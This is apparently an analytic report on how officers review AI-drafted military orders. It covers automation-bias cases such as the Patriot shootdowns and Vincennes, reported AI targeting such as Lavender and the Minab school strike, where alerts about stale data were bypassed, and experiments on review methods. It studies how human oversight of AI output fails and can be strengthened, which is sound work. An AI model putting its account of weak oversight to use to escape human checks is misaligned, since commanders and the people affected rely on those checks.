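No setting provides all three figures. The hospitals that log every draft don't know how many errors the drafts contained, and the researchers who planted errors gave doctors the drafts whether they wanted them or not. The most text goes unchanged in the setting that takes the least effort, where a surgeon answering a routine question can accept four lines at a glance. The least goes unchanged in visit notes, which take the most effort. The doctor has just spent a quarter of an hour or more with the patient and nearly always finds something to add.

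### What would be different about an order

Length would change the first filter most. Doctors ignore drafted replies partly because they can easily write their own. The Dutch clinicians took 88 seconds to write a 34-word reply. At that pace, one person would need about 11 and a half hours to write a 16,000-word brigade order, and the brigade had only 14 hours for all its planning. An officer who has a full draft at 2200 is unlikely to start from scratch, so the use rate should be far above the 20 per cent that American hospitals report. Whole groups of officers may still decline the tool, as two thirds of the emergency department doctors did, but that decision belongs to the headquarters, not to the commander reading the order.

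A longer order is also less likely to pass review unchanged, even if reviewers change very little of it. If a draft has 100 paragraphs and the staff changes each one independently with a probability of 2 per cent, the whole order has a 13 per cent chance of going out unchanged. An acceptance rate of 13 per cent would look like close supervision, even though 98 per cent of the paragraphs survived on average.

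Because orders follow a fixed format, more of a draft's words should survive review. The format also makes one kind of omission easier to catch, since a reader who knows it will notice if the sustainment paragraph is missing.

If several people reviewed a draft in turn, less of it would survive overall, but the commander would change less of the version she saw. Suppose a captain changes 20 per cent of the commitments in an AI-drafted order and the commander then changes 5 per cent of what reaches her. She leaves 95 per cent of her version unchanged, but 76 per cent of the AI draft survives. Radiology has a similar arrangement. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who worked from AI drafts produced better reports than those who wrote alone, scoring 4.36 against 4.12, before a senior radiologist revised and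 issued them. If the junior reviewer improves the draft, the senior reviewer has fewer errors to find and more reason to expect none.

Consistent drafts are riskier in war than in medicine because an enemy can exploit them. One of the Indian surgeons thought his hospital would welcome uniform answers, and patients do benefit when every doctor gives the same date for a check-up. In Boston, agreement between doctors rose from near chance to moderate. If brigade commanders using the same software came to favor the same plans, an opponent who had seen several of their attacks could predict the next one. Enemy action also makes the software's errors harder to identify, so officers learn less about it than a doctor who hears from the patient within the week.

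Time pressure should increase both the use of drafts and the share left unchanged. The Indian surgeons, who had no deadline, spent an average of 28 seconds on each drafted answer, including those they didn't edit, and 52 seconds on each answer they wrote themselves. Reviewers under time pressure would probably also catch a smaller share of errors, especially errors that take a phone call to confirm.

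The doctors had also just examined the patient, so they could compare the draft note with their own memory, an advantage their figures don't reflect. A commander can't check a fuel figure that way, but she has other private knowledge, such as what the division commander told her on the radio an hour ago. She will write that into the order, much as doctors add what the scribe never heard. Her edits should therefore be most useful in the intent and the main effort, where she knows more than the software.

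## What do military operations show about human review?

Hospitals can compare at least some AI drafts with the texts that doctors signed, but armed forces classify most of their review records. The public usually learns how a military review went only after it has failed badly. The evidence from operations therefore consists of a few official inquiries, a lot of anonymous reporting and several official denials, and most of it concerns targets rather than drafted orders.

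### A Tornado and an airliner

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, got no reply, and fired.

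The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The U.S. Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It had also taught them to recognise generic threats, but had taught them little about what Iraq could actually fire or about false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

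Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Iraqis launched few missiles. The panel estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

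A brigade staff has hours to review an order, while the Patriot crew had one minute. But a commander reading a drafted fuel figure depends on it much as the crew depended on a symbol on a screen, which was all they had to go by.

The crew of USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The official American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly measured that the aircraft was climbing and sending a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but left the crew to identify it. Crew members told the captain that it was descending and sending a military code, and he fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The West Point study of cadets treats this as a case of sailors rejecting a correct identification, which goes slightly further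 than the inquiry's findings.

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the inquiry suggested that crew members under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to an attack they expected, an expectation that did not come from a machine. Like a commander whose staff briefs her on an AI draft, the captain got the machine's information through other people.

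Inquiries like these follow disasters, so they can explain how a crew went wrong but can't show how often crews correctly accepted or overrode the same systems on other days.

### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources, six anonymous intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the military knew about one name in ten was wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

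The Israeli military denies much of this. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point study, think the early account was probably wrong, citing the Washington Post. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous sources and is contested.

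Even if the figure is right, it measures only how much opportunity officers had to check. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. Checking whether the person is a man catches only the mistakes that put a woman on the list. Judging the review would require knowing how many names the officers removed and how many of those were mistakes. Suppose 3,700 names were wrong and officers removed 400, 300 of them wrong. They would have caught about 8 per cent of the errors.

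The military's denial also leaves unclear whether review catches errors. The military describes an independent examination but has not said how many names its analysts reject. Spending an hour on each name instead of 20 seconds would not help if analysts still removed none of the wrong ones.

Shereshevsky also leaves open whether armies fighting intense urban wars, with deep hatred on both sides, would destroy much less without such systems. Human staffs might still generate as many targets as they could. Nobody has the comparison needed to find out, which is with a similar war fought without the software.

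### Hours of work in several minutes

The United States has officially confirmed less about its use of AI than reporters have described. On 11 March 2026, twelve days into the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He said the tools could do in seconds work that took hours and sometimes days, and added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

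*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites anonymous sources who said that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance while the military was planning the campaign. Claude, Anthropic's language model, powered part of Maven. A former senior defence official said that people still have to vet every target, whatever its origin. Staff nominate it, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it.

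The pace of the campaign's strikes is very weak evidence of how long anyone looked at each target, and no evidence of what reviewers changed. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds, and 5,500 by the day Cooper spoke, or about 460 a day. But many officers work in parallel, and the reviewers did much of their work before the strikes began. American planners had been developing targets in Iran for decades, and the Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites.

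Another figure, more relevant to drafted orders, comes from a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including working out how each target served the operation's objectives. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry said that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Matching targets to objectives is staff judgement, much like comparing courses of action. An officer who starts from the software's ranking has to look for reasons to disagree with it.

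The raid into Venezuela on 3 January might be a closer match, because the military reportedly used AI to plan it, but the reports give almost no other detail. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Anthropic learned only afterwards that its tools had been used. The article doesn't say whether the software summarised documents, compared options or drafted part of the plan, or what the officers did with its output. It does show how weak the oversight of such use can be. A company official said that Anthropic had not validated its model for compiling target lists, and the article found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so it had reasons to stress the risks.

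### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, President Trump said nobody would ever be able to say what happened, although a preliminary American review had already pointed to an American strike based on faulty intelligence.

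The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that by 2016 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. According to a press report relayed by Human Rights Watch (2026), Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the main database of possible targets.

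In March it was unclear whether Maven had nominated the school. The former official in the Washington Post's story warned against assuming it had, because he expected that the site was already on an older target list. Bloomberg later reported, citing people involved in the inquiry, that the site went into Maven still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility and "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". Maven therefore probably didn't discover the site, but it may have moved it up the list. It is unclear from this wording whether the software or an officer using it made the recommendation. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

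Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. According to The Decoder, reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the record. Citing the New York Times, The Decoder also reports that the imagery used was seven years old.

If that is right, lack of time may not explain the error. An image from 2019 should already have shown a school, because one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. An officer with the 2019 image might have seen the mistake in 20 seconds, but might have missed it after an hour with only the written record. This is another reason not to measure review by seconds per approval, since the information on the reviewer's screen also matters.

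### Warnings that commanders bypassed

In July, CNN reported that the system had warned about old data. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarises the report, the Pentagon's platform for developing targets included alerts telling staff to verify old information again, but commanders set them aside because they wanted to move quickly. *Culisele atacului american*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports that a target with such an alert needed a senior officer's approval before it could join the strike list. The Pentagon referred questions to Central Command, which declined to comment because its investigation was still under way.

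This account seems to conflict with Bloomberg's, in which sources said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information, though why they expected this is unclear. The accounts could both be true if the people working in Maven didn't see the alerts in the system that fed it. They describe different failures, however. Staff who assumed a record was sound because Maven didn't flag it made an omission error. Commanders who saw an alert and approved the target anyway weren't deferring to a machine, since they overrode the only machine advice that would have helped.

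The alerts may also have been too common to be useful. Much of the information behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had rushed to update the records before the war, starting with mobile targets and the sites most dangerous to American forces. That order protected American troops but left fixed sites such as the one at Minab near the back of the queue.

Suppose half of 1,000 targets carried an alert. A commander would know that 500 records were old, but not which one was a school. At two hours per record, checking them would take 1,000 hours, or a working week for 25 analysts. A staff could do that in a month of preparation, but hardly in the last days before an attack.

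The Minab site also never got a review from specialists in preventing civilian harm, who had routinely reviewed planned strikes in recent years, although no rule required it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these teams. Central Command's went from ten people to one, but Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says the command later refilled a few posts. It isn't clear whether the specialists would have questioned the record, but they would at least have looked for civilians, while the rest of the process looked for military targets.

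After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many. If CNN's account is right, the function will be of limited use as long as a senior officer in a hurry can still approve a flagged target.

### The findings nobody has published

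The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. According to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, the first two stages established within a week that the US was responsible for one strike. The third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Sources told CNN that this was unprecedented for such an important strike. An American official disagreed, saying that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

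A general from outside Central Command delivered that investigation's report to the command in April, but it was still unpublished in late October 2026. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that there was a plan to withhold it until after the November midterm elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). On 23 October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

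Petraeus is probably right, and so was Cooper, in a narrow sense. No published account describes software launching a missile on its own, and the site went through the usual stages of review. Nobody has said publicly who approved the strike. But if people made the final decision, they approved a strike on a school that was recorded as a military base. Official statements about human control describe who had the authority to stop the strike, but not whether any of those people had seen a recent picture of the building.

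### From a target list to an order

A commander can remove one target from a target list without changing the rest, but changing one part of an operation order usually means changing others, so commanders will probably find it harder to depart from a drafted order. Targets also go through a formal process with lawyers and a named level of approval, while a paragraph about fuel in an order gets only the staff's ordinary checks.

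The problem of stale records carries over most directly to AI-drafted orders. At Minab, the site was mislabeled before any ranking began, so a better ranking program would still have put it on the list. A drafted order that relies on yesterday's fuel figure has the same weakness.

The lesson of the bypassed alerts also applies to AI-drafted orders, but more tentatively, because the reports come from three anonymous sources describing one campaign. Drafting software could print the age of each figure in an order, and a commander would probably benefit from seeing that the fuel report was a day old. But if she were reviewing the order at 0200 and half the figures had the same note, she might approve them all, as commanders reportedly approved old targets before the Iran campaign.

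Mistakes in an order are also harder to trace than mistakes in a missile strike. At Minab, missile fragments and satellite images let outsiders work out within days what had probably happened. If a brigade runs out of fuel 15 kilometres short of its objective, the cause could be the draft, the logistics report, the enemy or the road, and journalists are unlikely to ask which figure the software supplied.

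## Which ways of reviewing catch more errors?

Before the Minab strike, commanders in a hurry reportedly approved targets whose records carried a warning about old information. A better way of reviewing AI drafts has to work for people who, like them, have a deadline and a finished product in front of them. It also has to keep reviewers from damaging sound drafts, since those who repair flawed plans tend to spoil some good ones. The most useful tests therefore measure what people did when the AI was right as well as when it was wrong.

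### Answering before the draft opens

A commander who writes down her own answer before seeing the software's draft can compare the two and check the points where they differ.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) describes a test in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's flags straight away. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then clicked a button to see the flags and could change their answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flags straight away reported it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who answered first. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the flags, although they had disagreed with the AI on well over a thousand.

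The table covers findings on which radiologists rarely disagree, so the right answer is fairly certain.

| Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the flags straight away | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, answering first lowers accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 when the AI is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Few headquarters would keep software that was wrong that often. But a draft's errors are most likely where the commander or her staff know something the software doesn't, so it makes sense to answer first on those few points and not on every paragraph.

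The flags also influenced radiologists more on findings that don't threaten the animal's health. Radiologists reported 76 per cent of those when they saw the flags straight away and 65 per cent when they answered first, while for critical findings the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. They had probably thought hard about the critical ones anyway. In a headquarters, answering first may therefore help more with the logistics officer's road tables than with the commander's main attack. It took little extra time, since both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

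A weaker version changes only the reading order. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), about 290 people read some background and then estimated a quantity, seeing an anchor either before or after the background. Their estimates covered 51 per cent of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68 per cent when it came later. If the draft has 200,000 gallons and the truth is 150,000, the equivalent estimates would be 174,500 and 166,000 gallons. The effect size printed in the paper is smaller than its averages imply, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Reading the logistics report before the draft should therefore help, but would not be enough to remove the draft's influence.

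In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it least tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had checked its answer. Those who relied on it most kept going back to its replies. Careful people may do these things anyway, so the study doesn't show that the reading order made anyone a better reviewer.

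The evidence closest to military planning comes from the flight-planning research described earlier. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel*, a paper about planning software for military analysts, that the flight-planning program's poor routes seemed to do less harm when people had explored the problem themselves before seeing its solution. They planned their own evaluation of intermediate and expert military planners, partly to learn whether the same is true for enemy courses of action.

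### Software that criticises the staff's plan

With a critiquing system, or critic, the staff writes the plan and the software reviews it. Canada's defence research agency, DRDC, defines a critic as software that takes a problem and the user's own partial or finished solution and returns a critique. The software drafts no plan that could anchor anyone. A critic can also work with limited knowledge. For example, a program with data only on bridge load limits can flag a problem with a route, even though it couldn't plan an attack. DRDC considers critics well suited to open-ended work and to users who don't want to hand over decisions, and both apply to a brigade commander.

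The flight-planning researchers also suggested that critics would reduce the harm from bad computer advice but, as Hayes and colleagues note, did not test this. Their experiment with pilots therefore supports the argument for critics but does not show what share of errors critics would catch.

Using AI as a critic means the staff has to write the plan itself and then spend time settling objections. If the critic raises 40 objections to an order and each takes three minutes, settling them takes two hours, even if only four matter. If the critic raises none, officers may conclude that the plan is sound. Some Central Command staff reportedly made a similar assumption when Maven did not flag stale records.

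### Several plans side by side

Showing a commander three courses of action instead of one recommendation should make it easier to disagree. The best figures come from question answering. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested "Top-2" assistance, which shows people the AI's two leading answers. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, this mostly helped people recognise a correct answer. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the confidence interval for the smaller gain ran from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7.

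The researchers also tried splitting each problem into smaller questions, which people answered without seeing the AI's answers. That reduced the risk of copying a mistake but did not reliably improve accuracy on either kind of question.

Extra options help even less if they all rest on the same outdated fuel figure. Weasel handles this better than a ranked list does, because the analyst can change the assumptions behind the options. For example, she specifies whether the enemy will cover every avenue of approach, and the program generates the enemy courses of action that fit. Hayes and colleagues had watched expert analysts fix on an assumption and forget to question it when the situation changed.

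Even so, Weasel looks only for likely enemy courses. The analyst has to think of the most dangerous one herself, and it may not fit her assumptions. A commander who wants real alternatives should probably ask for courses built on different assumptions, such as one with today's fuel, one with a resupply and one with the main bridge destroyed. But reading three full courses could easily use up the time she needs to check one.

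### Questions before approval

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can continue. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 people online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click for the advice, answer before they saw it, or wait 30 seconds for it. A comparison group worked without AI.

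| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps did not lower overall accuracy, and they more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. People without AI still did far better on those questions. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate ones. The steps mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

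Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested steps that made people examine AI-written plans before judging them, and theirs is the experiment closest to reviewing a drafted order. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step before giving a verdict. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

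People who had to identify an assumption accepted flawed plans least often, and people who had to imagine a failure accepted them most often. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so no question did significantly better than the "Proceed" button.

The paper's appendix contradicts its main result. After adjusting for differences between participants, accuracy is 33 per cent for the assumptions group and 52 per cent for the group with no question. The order of all four groups is reversed, and the tasks with planted errors become the easier ones instead of the harder ones. The most likely explanation is that the statistical model counted mistakes as correct answers, in which case the appendix supports the main result. But the paper presents the figures as accuracy, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the assumptions question helps.

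One participant interviewed in the same study had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. When the program asked for an assumption, the participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information it had never received. An officer who asked what assumptions the limit of advance depends on might find the old fuel figure the same way.

### Explanations that a reader can check

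Explanations have a mixed record. Extra information closed the approval gap in the Israeli study, but it may not have led people to approve the right strikes. In the meal experiment, everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the 8 per cent shows that explanations didn't protect people from wrong advice, but not whether they made things worse.

Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which some explanations made people more confident in the system and so more likely to accept its errors. Other explanations reduced over-reliance, either by leaving out part of the reasoning so that people had to work it out, or by contrasting the AI's choice with a plausible alternative.

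The most important thing about an explanation in an order is probably whether it gives the reader something to check. A reader can check "Fuel: 200,000 gallons, logistics report of 0600 yesterday" with one phone call. "This axis offers the best balance of speed and protection" sounds like a reason, but nobody can test it at 0230. Explanations also make the order longer, which leaves less time for every other check.

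### Planted errors and audits

A headquarters can plant errors in exercise drafts to find out what its reviewers miss, then tell them which ones they let through. This may help reviewers catch more errors, since people in the Wharton experiments rejected more wrong answers when they received pay and immediate feedback. Planted errors also make a reliable program look less reliable, and people monitor a machine more closely when its reliability varies.

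One exercise won't measure the catch rate precisely. Even if reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could still be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Someone also has to write believable errors, keep a list of them, and make sure none reaches a real order.

A headquarters can estimate how many errors remain in a real order by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two officers read the same draft separately. Suppose the first finds 8 errors, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second officer found half of the first officer's errors, so his 6 are probably about half of all the errors, for a total of about 12. Together they found 10, so about two remain. This estimate is usually too low, because errors that one officer has trouble seeing tend to be hard for the other to see. But the method needs only a second reader and no planted errors.

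### Training

Training is the easiest remedy to order but one of the least supported by evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training does not prevent automation bias. It can even teach the wrong habit, as it did when Patriot crews learned to trust their system. Instructions may not be enough either. In the study of everyday tasks, most people failed to fix the currency plan even though the tutorial had explained the rule it broke.

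In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI tools were less likely to change their verdict after answering the questions, so experience with these tools isn't the same as scepticism either.

The West Point study can't show whether training helps, because it included no untrained cadets. Training may work better if it covers the mistakes that a particular program makes, such as the reversed phase lines and invented control measures that section chiefs found at Fort Polk. The staff would then need a new list of mistakes whenever the software changed.

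### Two hours with one brigade order

Nobody seems to have tested a full review procedure on a military staff. The Israeli experiments tested the effect of giving serving personnel extra information, and the Weasel evaluation was to include military planners. Most of the other evidence comes from veterinary radiologists, online volunteers and pilots. The best supported steps are answering a few questions first, reading the sources before the draft and naming the assumptions, and all three fit into two hours.

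Suppose software finishes a brigade's 16,000-word order at 0200, and the order goes to the battalions at 0400. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 64 minutes to read it.

| Time | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0200–0230 | Commander | Reads the division's order and the latest enemy and fuel reports, then writes one page of her own |
| 0200–0230 | Logistics officer, engineer, intelligence officer and fire support officer | Work out their main figures from source reports |
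| 0230–0300 | Commander | Reads the mission, intent, scheme of manoeuvre and battalion tasks |
| 0230–0300 | The same four officers | Read a quarter of the order each, including their own annexes |
| 0300–0320 | Everyone | Go through the differences, and the commander decides |
| 0320–0350 | Plans captain and executive officer | Correct the order and look for every place a change affects |
| 0350–0400 | Commander | Reads the changed paragraphs and signs |

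The plans captain who ran the software keeps the AI draft closed until 0230. By then the commander has drawn a limit of advance on a blank map, chosen the main effort and the size of the reserve, set the weights for comparing courses of action, and written down what would make her call off the attack. The executive officer writes the time on the commander's page and files it with the unedited draft.

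Three items deserve a calculation by hand, because their inputs change quickly and much of the order depends on them.

- **Fuel:** At the draft's rate of use, today's 150,000 gallons support 45 kilometres. If the commander wants to keep a tenth in reserve, 135,000 gallons take the brigade 40.5 kilometres.
- **March time:** At 15 kilometres an hour, the first vehicle covers 45 kilometres in three hours. A column of 200 vehicles spaced 100 metres apart is 20 kilometres long, so the last one arrives 80 minutes later. A draft that forgets the length of the column will have the battalion ready to attack at 0700 when it is still arriving until 0820.
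- **Bridges:** The engineer lists every bridge on the route from the map, not from the draft, and compares its load limit with the weight of a tank.

Some evidence supports keeping arithmetic away from the language model. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran AI agents through 280 complete social science studies. When the agents worked without constraints, 72 per cent of the runs had critical failures. The rate was 16 per cent when ordinary code did the data work and estimation and a person had to approve the work at three points. A further 80 runs suggested that the code and the approvals each helped. Planning an attack is very different from analysing a dataset, but both involve arithmetic, and a calculator works as well as pencil and paper for a fuel calculation if someone enters today's figure.

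At 0300 the commander has 45 kilometres on her page, the logistics officer has also calculated 45, and the AI draft has 60. She moves the line to 45. On another point she may accept the draft, for example because it places an artillery battery where it can cover both battalions and she had not thought of that. She writes a one-line reason for each decision. If nobody knows the answer, she names the person who will find out, and the battalions get that part in a later order.

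Reviewing the differences won't reveal mistakes that she and the software share, so the executive officer picks two points on which they agree and asks where each figure came from. Each section chief also names one assumption that his part of the order depends on. This procedure would still miss an error in the fuel report itself, and perhaps a reversed phase line in an annex that its reader skimmed.

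### What officers may object to

Two hours is a seventh of the brigade's 14 hours of planning time, and the first half hour may feel wasted because a finished order is waiting. The radiologists who answered first took no longer overall, but whether that would hold in a headquarters is unknown. Skipping the review when time is short may also be risky. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave an AI's estimate about half the weight on average, and more under time pressure, though the Wharton experiments and the anchoring studies found no such increase. A commander with only ten minutes should probably still do the fuel calculation and draw her own line on the map, but skip the annexes.

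Officers may also dislike the extra steps, but their preferences are a poor guide to what works, and a headquarters that chooses its review screen by what its users like could easily choose the one that catches the fewest errors. People in the study by Buçinca and colleagues found the designs with forcing steps more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Those who most liked the system they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people rated answering both kinds of question as the most helpful, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

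The checks may also become routine. The session with the meals lasted about 15 minutes and the one with the AI plans about an hour, so neither shows what happens after three months of nightly orders. One warning sign would be a commander's page that matches the draft on every point for 20 orders in a row. She may agree with the software that often, or she may have started writing the page after looking at the draft. The timestamps on the two files would help tell which.

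## Who decides when a draft is approved almost unchanged?

Suppose the brigade commander signs an order containing 100 commitments about which unit does what, where and when. She has pulled the limit of advance back from 60 kilometres to 45 because of the logistics officer's fuel figure, and two other commitments changed with it. The other 97 stand as the software wrote them. Pentagon officials say commanders remain in charge of every decision, so they would say she decided. A critic might answer that she approved an order the software had already decided.

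They may not disagree about anything that happened. Calling someone the decider can mean at least four things, and each gives a test that the same order can pass or fail:

- authority: she had the right to approve the order
- difference: the outcome would have changed if she had judged otherwise, and she would have stopped a bad draft
- understanding: she can give the reasons for the plan and name the alternatives she rejected
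- authorship: she set the options and the criteria for choosing between them

### The right to approve

She passes the authority test easily. American joint doctrine, as Wilcox and Metcalf quote it, defines command as the "exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". She has that authority, and the software has none. But she would pass just as easily if she had signed at 0204 without reading a page. Legal responsibility largely follows authority too, so a court could hold her liable for an unlawful order whether a captain or a program drafted it.

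Recent American policy relies heavily on this test. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the aim as preserving clear lines of accountability. Small Wars Journal summarises the memorandum as keeping commanders at every level personally accountable, but only for following its rules on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance.

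The Pentagon's best-known rule, Directive 3000.09, goes beyond authority to address judgement. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

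That sentence sets a requirement for the weapon's design. A designer can meet it by giving the operator a screen and a way to stop the attack, whether or not she thinks about what is on the screen. A separate clause does require the people who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care, but the directive doesn't define "appropriate" in either place. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the text, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had not changed. American diplomats have defended the vagueness at the United Nations, arguing that the right amount of judgement differs by weapon and situation. That is a fair argument, but the vagueness makes it hard to show that anyone has ever used too little judgement.

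The directive is also limited to weapon systems, so a program that drafts an operation order falls outside it, even if the order sends covered weapons into battle. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, a program that fills in the order's target list might be covered, but one that calculates fuel and march times almost certainly would not be.

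The directive's text may soon change, since the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, a deadline that passed on 3 September. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, an account of the UN talks published later that month, still described the January 2023 version as the American policy. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020, under which personnel remain responsible for the AI they use, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI.

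The Pentagon has set more specific rules for AI-generated code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, instructions in force since 8 September treat such code as "unverified input". Developers stay fully accountable for it, a person must review changes that affect safety or security, and each project must keep a record of the models and versions it used. A captain who asks a model for a script to sort fuel reports therefore works under stricter written rules than the directive sets for a captain who asks for a fuel plan.

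### Would she have stopped a bad one?

The difference test has two parts, and the commander can pass one and fail the other. One part concerns her power. At 0230 she could have sent the main attack along the southern road, and the staff would have had time to rewrite the order. At 0350 the same instruction would have meant missing the deadline or sending the battalions an incomplete order. Her authority was the same at both times, but by 0350 she had much less power to change the plan.

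Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional officer in an extreme version of this position. Her software has already drafted the strike orders and gives her 60 seconds to authorise them. She can refuse, but jamming stops her from reaching the unit that could confirm the threat.

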